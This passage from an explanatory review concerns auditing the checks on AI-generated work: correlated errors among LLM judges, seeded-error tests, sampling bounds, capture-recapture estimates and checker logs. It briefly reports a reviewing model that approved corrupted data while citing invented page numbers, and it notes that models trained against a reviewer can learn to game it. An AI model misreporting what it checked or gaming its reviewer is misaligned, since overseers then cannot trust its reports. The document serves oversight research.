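With *r* at 0.39, the two checks together would catch 75% of the errors. The second would catch only 37% of the errors that got past the first, although it catches 60% alone. The *G* in the cost rule is the gain from adding a check to the ones already in use, so it is often much smaller than you would expect from the check's own recall.

The figure of 0.39 is the average correlation that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine LLMs from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

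*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For nine judges this comes to 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The researchers deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable minority readings.

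*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect when judges chose the better of two answers. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different models helped somewhat. Errors had an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training.

A text search and an LLM are likely to share fewer errors than two LLMs, because they work differently. But an exact test can also share faults with the work it checks. Anand and Singh consider an automatic test that is cheap and reliable until the tool that runs it breaks, and the agents may have used that same tool for their work. Suppose such a test catches 80% of errors when the tool works and 20% when it doesn't, while an independent reviewer catches 70% either way. If cost is no concern, the reviewer is the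 better choice when the chance that the tool is broken exceeds one in six.

### Spending effort where it is most useful

A system doesn't have to check every item to the same depth. Under the cost rule, an item warrants more effort when an error there would have serious consequences, when an error is likely, or when the deeper check is especially good at finding that kind of error.

Stakes are often the easiest of these to judge in advance. *Grading the Graders* bases its advice on the stakes and on whether a program can test the property exactly. If errors would have serious consequences and such a program exists, the paper requires using it. If no program can test the property, it recommends using an LLM judge plus human review and clearly labeling the remaining risk. When errors would have only minor consequences, it warns against overspending. By this standard, a model checking its own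 work may be enough for a draft summary but not for a hospital discharge summary. The right depth also depends on who produced the work, which is why Lean's manual recommends stronger checks for proofs that may be malicious.

Complexity is a less reliable guide. A complicated item is more likely to contain an error, but a deeper check may also be worse at finding it. Jenq and Shen (2026) ran into this problem in *BudgetVerify*, where six models answered questions about company reports. Each answer could receive no check, a light check for obvious slips, or a full check in which the model solved the problem again and compared the results. Some wrong answers stayed wrong after either check, so checking them wasted effort.

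Jenq and Shen trained a small program to choose among the three options. It used information available before any check, such as the length of the question, the size of the table and the model's stated confidence. For each training example, they had run all three options and recorded

(1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not) − *λ* × cost,

and the program learned to predict which option scored highest. A larger *λ* makes it choose cheaper checks. For all six models, this gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than applying one option to everything. The first increases in spending brought most of the gain. In some settings, the program even matched or beat a full check on every answer, probably because the full check sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

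Uncertainty can also guide where to spend checking effort within a single answer. Bouchard and colleagues tested ways to score each claim in a long answer against other answers by the same LLM to the same question. In one of the simplest, a small language model estimates the probability that each of the other answers implies the claim, and the score is the average of these probabilities. This method worked about as well as any they tested.

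Using more than five extra answers brought little further improvement. Scoring claims generally separated right from wrong better than scoring sentences, though there were about five times as many claims to score.

In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. Of every 100 claims, 28 were wrong, and about 23 of those were in the lower-scoring half. A deeper check of only that half against sources could therefore cover about 82% of the errors while checking half as many claims. The other five errors would not get a deeper check, because the model repeated them consistently.

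The scores rank claims better than they estimate probabilities, so using them directly as *p* in the cost rule would be a mistake. They may also be more reliable on some inputs than others, which limits the gain from using them to allocate checks, according to *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026). For high-risk uses, Bouchard and colleagues suggest judging an answer by its lowest-scoring claim, although the average score is a better guide to the answer's overall accuracy.

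Newer methods adjust the amount of checking as they go. The method in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) first uses exact rules to discard impossible steps in a mathematical solution, then uses more LLM checks where the choice between the remaining steps is uncertain. It used 44% fewer checks than the alternatives and gave more accurate answers. The system in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi, 2026) learns which of several verifiers to use for each incoming answer. It provably limits how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, even if the questions change over time.

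### Should training and everyday use have the same check?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that an automatic check should work differently in training than in everyday use. In training, the check produces a reward and nobody has to investigate its false alarms, so they want it to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is over-sensitive. It can also use information that a reviewer in everyday use lacks, such as exactly what the task required.

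In everyday use, the reviewer has to infer what the programmer intended, and every false alarm takes someone's time. Trębacz and colleagues accept slightly lower recall for higher precision, because developers will ignore or switch off a tool that is slow or often wrong.

They also warn against using one checker for both purposes. A model trained to satisfy the reviewer may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that people find frustrating. If false alarms in training follow a pattern, the model can also learn to avoid a correct way of doing things.

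The opposing argument is that some missed errors are too harmful to accept for the sake of convenience. Verma points out that false alarms burden reviewers, but missed errors give false reassurance. A very precise automated reviewer comments less often, and people may take a lack of comments as proof that the work is sound. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this danger and want developers to use the automated reviewer to support their own judgement.

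OpenAI's own formula supports high recall when an error would do severe harm, because a large *C*(saved) makes even an unlikely finding worth reporting. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much harm errors and false alarms do in a particular setting. One reviewer can use different thresholds for different problems, reporting a possible security hole on slight evidence but a possible inefficiency only when it is nearly certain. OpenAI's reviewer already accepts instructions on how much to report, from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible.

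The harm from a false alarm also depends on who receives it. Authors who run a citation checker on their own draft lose only a few minutes to a false alarm, so they might reasonably choose a more sensitive setting. *HALLMARK* warns that when a conference uses the same checker to screen submissions, each flag is an accusation against a named author. The conference would therefore need higher precision and a person to confirm every flag before it acts.

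Human review can also cost so much that automation is no longer worthwhile. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated companies, compares the cost of checking an output with the cost of producing it. Copying fields from a form takes longer than checking them, so an AI tool can save money even if a person checks everything. But when checking a judgement takes nearly as much work as making it, a tool whose output needs full review saves little.

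## How can an overseer test whether its checks are deep enough?

An overseer can seed errors and count how many its checks flag, re-examine a sample of approved work, estimate missed errors from the overlap between two checkers, or inspect a checker's records. A good audit needs at least the first two, because seeding shows which kinds of error a check misses and sampling shows how often errors get through in practice.

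### Seeding errors of graded subtlety

Programmers have long used mutation testing to check their tests. They deliberately break a correct program with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and see whether any test fails. The altered program is called a mutant. The tests kill the mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise it survives. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, traces the method to a 1978 paper by DeMillo and colleagues.

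The same method works on other checkers:

1. Collect work that experts have examined closely and found correct.
2. Make altered copies with one error each, graded by how much evidence a checker has to open to notice the error. Record where that evidence is.
3. Mix the altered copies with the originals and run the checker as usual.
4. For each grade, compare the share of altered copies it flags with the share of originals it flags.
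5. Find the grade at which the difference shrinks to almost nothing.

These are invented results for a citation checker, with 100 altered sentences in each grade:

| Seeded error | Altered sentences flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | 98% | 6% |
| The year is wrong | 91% | 6% |
| The figure is not in the cited table | 74% | 6% |
| The figure is in the table but measures something else | 9% | 6% |

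Recall drops sharply at the last grade, where the three-point difference could easily be chance. This checker probably searches the table for the figure but doesn't read the labels. Verma graded legal citation errors in a similar way, and recall fell furthest when only the page was wrong.

Each grade needs many examples. If a checker catches 60% of 30 seeded errors, its true recall could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. With 100 errors, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

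Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, used mutation testing on LLM judges that compare software diagrams with written descriptions. A diagram for a library system, for example, might show books, members and loans, with the properties of each. The researchers made 547 mutants using 11 kinds of change and tested three LLMs with two prompts each. The judges caught 82.4% of the mutants overall, but the rate varied by kind:

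| Change to the diagram | Caught |
|---|---|
| Remove a property | 62.3% |
| Remove a class (a main concept) | 72.6% |
| Add a plausible class that the description doesn't justify | 76.5% |
| Add a class from an unrelated subject | 95.8% |
| Add a property from an unrelated subject | 97.8% |

Omissions were again among the hardest errors to detect. Delcourt and colleagues suggest reporting the easiest mutants separately, because they raise the overall figure without showing much about subtler errors.

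A judge can also score well by flagging everything as an error. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex caught similar shares of the mutants, 86.6% and 87.1%. But when people reviewed the problems that the two models reported in unaltered diagrams, they found that only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's were valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's.

An overseer can test whether its checks are deep enough by comparing each altered item with its original. Mohammadi built a simulated customer support desk with a scripted agent that always handled refunds correctly, then deliberately added faults to the agent's work. One kind of fault had the agent issue a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The final reply to the customer stayed the same, as it did for three other kinds of fault.

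An LLM judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four kinds of fault. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical with and without them. Mohammadi compared the faulty runs with the correct runs they came from and found that the judge had flagged both at the same rate.

The same model caught all 200 of these faults when it saw every step and was told to check each one, and it flagged none of 100 correct runs. But it caught only 18% of the faults in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply, so showing it more evidence had not made it check all of that evidence.

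### Are seeded errors realistic?

The main weakness of seeding is that the auditor invents the errors, so a checker might catch all of them and still miss the mistakes that people or AI systems actually make.

An auditor can at least check whether the seeded errors cover the kinds that occur naturally. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) did this for LLM explanations of security flaws in code. LLM judges listed the mistakes they found in real explanations, and nearly all fell into the eight categories that the researchers were already seeding. But the judges disagreed about how common some categories were, so this doesn't show that the seeded errors occurred in realistic proportions.

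Some seeded errors may not be real errors. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, a sound check should not flag 24 of the 132 seeded changes. Excluding them raised the recall of the paper's own tests from 47.7% to 58.3%. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants and judged 10 borderline because the change did little harm. People therefore need to inspect the seeded errors a checker misses before counting them as its failures.

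The overseer can instead test checkers on real errors that escaped earlier checks. Whenever somebody reports an error in approved work, the overseer saves the version that the checker approved and later runs new checkers on it. CRBugBench, the test of code review bots, includes 500 such bugs, and the best bot caught fewer of them than of the bugs human reviewers had caught. An audit using only bugs that reviewers had caught would therefore have made that bot look better.

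Escaped errors have their own bias, since they include only those that somebody eventually noticed. They also take months to collect, and the published corrections may be in a newer model's training data. A sensible compromise is to seed the kinds of errors that have escaped, with enough of each kind to measure recall.

### Re-examining a random sample

Seeding measures what share of the errors an overseer chose to plant are caught, but it doesn't show how many errors remain in approved work. To estimate that number, the overseer can recheck a random sample of approved items in more depth, for example by having an expert read every cited page.

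Suppose the expert examines 300 approved items and finds no errors. That doesn't prove the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* items is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If the expert finds no errors in 300 items, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The bound rises to about 1.6% with one error and about 2.6% with three.

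Mohammadi gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the false-alarm rate of the judge that flagged none of 100 correct runs, while the rule of three gives 3%. Mohammadi's bound is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

The error rate in approved work also gives an estimate of recall. Suppose the checker approved 10,000 items and caught 150 real errors. If the upper bound on that error rate is 1%, the checker missed at most 100 errors, so its recall was at least 150/250, or 60%.

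These calculations assume that the deeper check catches every error. If it catches only 80% of the errors it examines, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. The expert may also be too strict. Including known good items in the review, as in METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), shows how many rejections come from the expert's strictness rather than from actual errors.

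The main weakness is the amount of expert work required. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the expert would have to examine 3,000 items without finding an error.

### Sampling more where errors are likely

Stratified sampling helps when errors are rare but the overseer knows roughly where to look. The overseer divides the work into groups, samples each group separately and weights each group's results by its size.

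In an invented example, a checker has approved 10,000 citations that still contain 50 errors. Of these citations, 1,000 point to a specific page of a long document, and they contain 40 of the errors. The expert has time to check 300 citations.

| | Simple random sample | 150 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the expert should expect to find | 1.5 | about 6 |
| Chance of finding none | 22% | under 1% |
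| Typical uncertainty in the estimated error rate | 0.41 percentage points | 0.29 percentage points |

If the expert finds 6 errors among the 150 page citations and none among the 150 others, the estimated error rate is

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.4%.

A simple random sample would need about 580 citations to be equally precise. The stratified sample also gives the overseer more examples of what the checker misses.

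However, stratifying can weaken the upper bound. If 300 citations drawn from the whole set contain no errors, the upper bound on the total is about 100. If a stratified sample contains no errors, the larger group alone could still have about 180, because only 150 of the sampled citations come from that group.

The overseer may prefer to re-examine the whole of a risky group. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate in the work that remains unreviewed:

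*p*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*).

Here *p* is the error rate before the review, *b* is the share of items the expert reviews, and *R* is the share of all errors that those items contain. In the example, the expert reviews the 1,000 page citations, which make up 10% of the items and contain 80% of the errors. The error rate in the other 9,000 items is 0.5% × 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.11%.

### Estimating missed errors from the overlap of two checkers

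Ecologists use the capture-recapture method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software inspectors have used the method since a paper by Eick and colleagues, which treated the defects each inspector found as one catch.

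The procedure has four steps:

1. Have two checkers examine the same work without seeing each other's findings.
2. Confirm which of their findings are real errors.
3. Count how many errors each found and how many both found.
4. Multiply the first two numbers and divide by the third.

Suppose checker A finds 40 errors, checker B finds 30, and 20 are the same. B found half of the errors that A found. If B is equally good at finding the others, its 30 errors are half of the total, so there are about 60:

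40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 20, or 50 different errors, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

Step 2 matters because false alarms inflate the estimate. If A also reported 10 false alarms and nobody removed them, the calculation would give 50 × 30 / 20, or 75 errors. Ecologists have the same problem when a genetic test error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

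Shared blind spots, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Suppose the work contains another 40 errors that neither checker can detect. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 60 when the true total is 100. Partial blind spots also make the estimate too low, because B will do better on the errors that A found than on the rest.

The results of Yang and colleagues show how large this effect can be, because the total number of bugs is already known. Of CRBugBench's 1,000 public bugs, human reviewers caught 500, Claude Opus 5 caught 719, and both caught 398. The formula estimates the total as 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903 bugs, which would leave 82 that both missed. In fact, both missed 179. The estimated total is only 10% too low, but the estimate of missed bugs is less than half the true figure.

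Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If people first remove the false alarms and the estimate of missed errors is high, there are probably at least that many, but a low estimate is not good evidence that few remain.

### Do different models miss the same errors?

Models share many more errors than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

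More recent tests have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In Kohli's study, when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

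Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted. On multiple-choice versions of some of the same questions, this almost never happened, perhaps because at least one model will often guess correctly. A multiple-choice test may therefore hide blind spots that affect checkers in ordinary use.

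Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models, using the models' written answers and probes, which are simple programs that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depends on how accurate each model is, and a more independent partner may be less accurate.

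Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims in 6 out of 100 pairs, they share at least 6 errors. They may share more, because the method misses pairs where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those answers don't contradict each other.

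An audit is better when it pairs checkers that work in different ways, such as a person and a model, or a model and an exact test. But the CRBugBench calculation shows that even a person and a model can miss enough of the same errors to distort the estimate.

### Inspecting the checker's records

Counting missed errors doesn't explain why the checker missed them. A log of the files, pages and searches it opened can help:

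1. Take a set of seeded or escaped errors and write down the decisive evidence for each one, such as a page, a table row or a second file.
2. Search the log to see whether the checker opened that evidence.
3. If it did, look for a comment on the right passage.
4. If there is a comment, decide whether it identifies the actual error.

A checker that never opened the evidence needs better access, a better search or instructions to look there. One that opened the evidence but missed the error needs more effort, a different unit of checking or a better model. In CRBugBench, about nine in ten misses happened after the checker had opened the evidence. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, had more trouble diagnosing the bug than finding the faulty file. It commented on the file in 91.9% of runs and identified the bug in 75%.

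The method's main weakness is that a checker can open a page without reading it carefully, so if the log shows that the decisive evidence was in the checker's input, an overseer can conclude only that the checker had the opportunity to catch the error. If the evidence was never in the input, any correct flag was a guess or came from something the model already knew.

The log has to come from the software that runs the checker, because a model's own account of what it checked is unreliable. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested a model that reviewed data people had copied from research papers. The researchers swapped entries between columns and between papers, which made 40 cells wrong. The model approved all 40 and cited page numbers for them. The researchers also inserted four pieces of random text, and the model approved three, citing false page numbers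 for two.

A checker can produce records that a program verifies. In the system described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), an AI investigator must submit each claim with a locator, which gives the exact place of the evidence. A program then reopens the source at that place. The program checks exact claims itself, such as whether the stored goal for a house fund is $20,000. It sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the cited content. If the program can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim. The system keeps both accepted and rejected claims so an auditor can review them.

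These records show that the evidence exists and supports the claim, but not that the investigator looked everywhere it should have. Without a separate list of the decisive evidence, an auditor can't tell that a file is missing from the records.

### Who should run the audit?

The people who built a checker know its likely faults, but they also have a reason to want good results. Even if they don't intend to mislead, this can affect the many small decisions they make about what counts as an error and as catching one. Companies that sell code review bots show how much these decisions matter.

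Greptile's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* (2025) is the original source of the 82% recall mentioned earlier. In July 2025 the company tested five bots, including its own, on 50 pull requests from five projects. Each pull request had one known bug, and to catch it a bot had to identify the faulty code in a comment on the right line. False alarms did not affect the score. Greptile's bot caught 41 of the 50 bugs, and the next best caught 29.

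Greptile's 45% recall comes from Utture (2025), *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, published in December by Augment Code, a rival of Greptile. The benchmark used 50 pull requests from the same five projects but an "expanded and corrected" list of problems to find. Augment's own bot came first, with 55% recall.

The two tests differ in both the answer key and the date, so we can't tell which caused the difference in results. A test by a third company, Tenki, separates some of the causes. *How we benchmark AI code reviewers* (Elsayed) describes how Tenki re-scored the comments that Greptile's bot made in July 2025, which are still public. The table shows all the results for Greptile, along with a later one from an outside benchmark run by Martian, reported on Greptile's website in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026).

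| Who scored the bot | What it had to find | Greptile's recall | Top-ranked bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | The one known bug in each of 50 pull requests | 82% | Greptile |
| Augment Code | Every problem on an expanded list | 45% | Augment Code |
| Tenki | At least one bug in each of 50 pull requests | 62% | Tenki |
| Tenki | Every one of 122 bugs | 36% | Tenki |
| Martian | Problems in Martian's own benchmark | 50.6% | Greptile |

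Tenki re-scored the same comments, so changes to the product can't explain the fall from 82%. Counting every bug accounts for the drop from 62% to 36%. The drop from 82% to 62% is more surprising, because finding any bug in a pull request should be at least as easy as finding one particular bug. Tenki's LLM judges probably rejected some comments that Greptile had accepted.

The size of the test matters less here. Greptile succeeded in 41 of 50 cases, so its true recall under its own rules could plausibly be between 69% and 90%. That range is wide, but none of the other results fall within it.

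DeepSource, which itself sells a review bot, found in February 2026 that every vendor with a published benchmark had come first in its own. It recommends that someone with no financial interest run the test on at least 100 real errors, with judges who can't see which tool produced which comment. It also recommends making the data and individual verdicts public.

If an overseer publishes the whole test, as the Lean Kernel Arena does for proof checkers, others can repeat the audit, but developers can also tune a checker to the published errors. The overseer could instead publish part of the test and keep the rest secret. The team that uses the checker can describe the kinds of error that would do the most harm, while an outsider chooses the examples and scores the results.

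### Testing the judge that scores the audit

In a large audit, an LLM judge often decides whether a checker's comment describes the seeded error. The judge's mistakes can make the checker look better or worse than it is.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction. Applied to an audit, it works as follows. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the checker's real catches as catches and 70% of its misses as misses. If the checker really caught 40% of the errors, the judge will report a recall of

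0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%.

If *s* is the reported recall, and *c* and *m* are the shares of catches and misses that the judge recognises, then

true recall = (*s* + *m* − 1) / (*c* + *m* − 1).

This gives (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 40%. With this judge, recall looks too high when its true value is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. A poor judge can therefore hide the drop in recall that graded seeding is supposed to find.

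People have to label some of the checker's results to measure *c* and *m*. If they label 100 real catches and 100 real misses, the corrected recall in this example would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, even with unlimited seeded errors. If the judge recognised 95% of both catches and misses, the uncertainty would fall to between 3 and 4 points with the same number of labels, so improving the judge may help more than labelling more results.

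An auditor who compares two checkers should measure the judge's accuracy on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same correction for different models by default, because a judge may be more accurate on one model's output than on another's. Kim and colleagues found that a judge relying on its own answers gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially models from the same company. Giving the judge a written description of each seeded error should reduce this problem, since it then has the right answer.

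### How often does an audit need repeating?

An audit describes the system as it was when the overseer tested it, and that system can change quickly. On CRBugBench's public bugs, Claude Opus 5 caught about 50% more bugs than a model from five months earlier. With some switches between models, overall recall rose even though up to 8.9% of the bugs went from caught to missed. Yang and colleagues recommend testing review bots periodically as the models and the code change.

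A judge can flag faults at a different rate even when its model and prompt stay the same. Mohammadi reran the judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply, using a newer version of the software that runs the model. On the old version, the judge had flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the kind of fault. On the new one, it flagged between 20% and 26%. The judge could not distinguish these faults from correct runs on either version, so an overseer who watched only recall might have wrongly concluded that it had become worse at detecting them.

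It is more useful to repeat the seeded test whenever the checker's model, prompt, tools or supporting software changes than on a fixed timetable. A change in the model that writes the work is also a reason to repeat the test, because the new model may make different kinds of mistakes. Keeping some of the seeded errors the same makes results comparable between tests, and adding errors the checker recently missed keeps the test relevant.

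An overseer can keep sampling at random between these tests. If an expert re-examines 25 approved items a week and finds no errors, the sample reaches 300 items after 12 weeks, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate among approved items. If the checker's model changes after six weeks, only the last 150 items are evidence about the new system, so the bound after 12 weeks is 2%.
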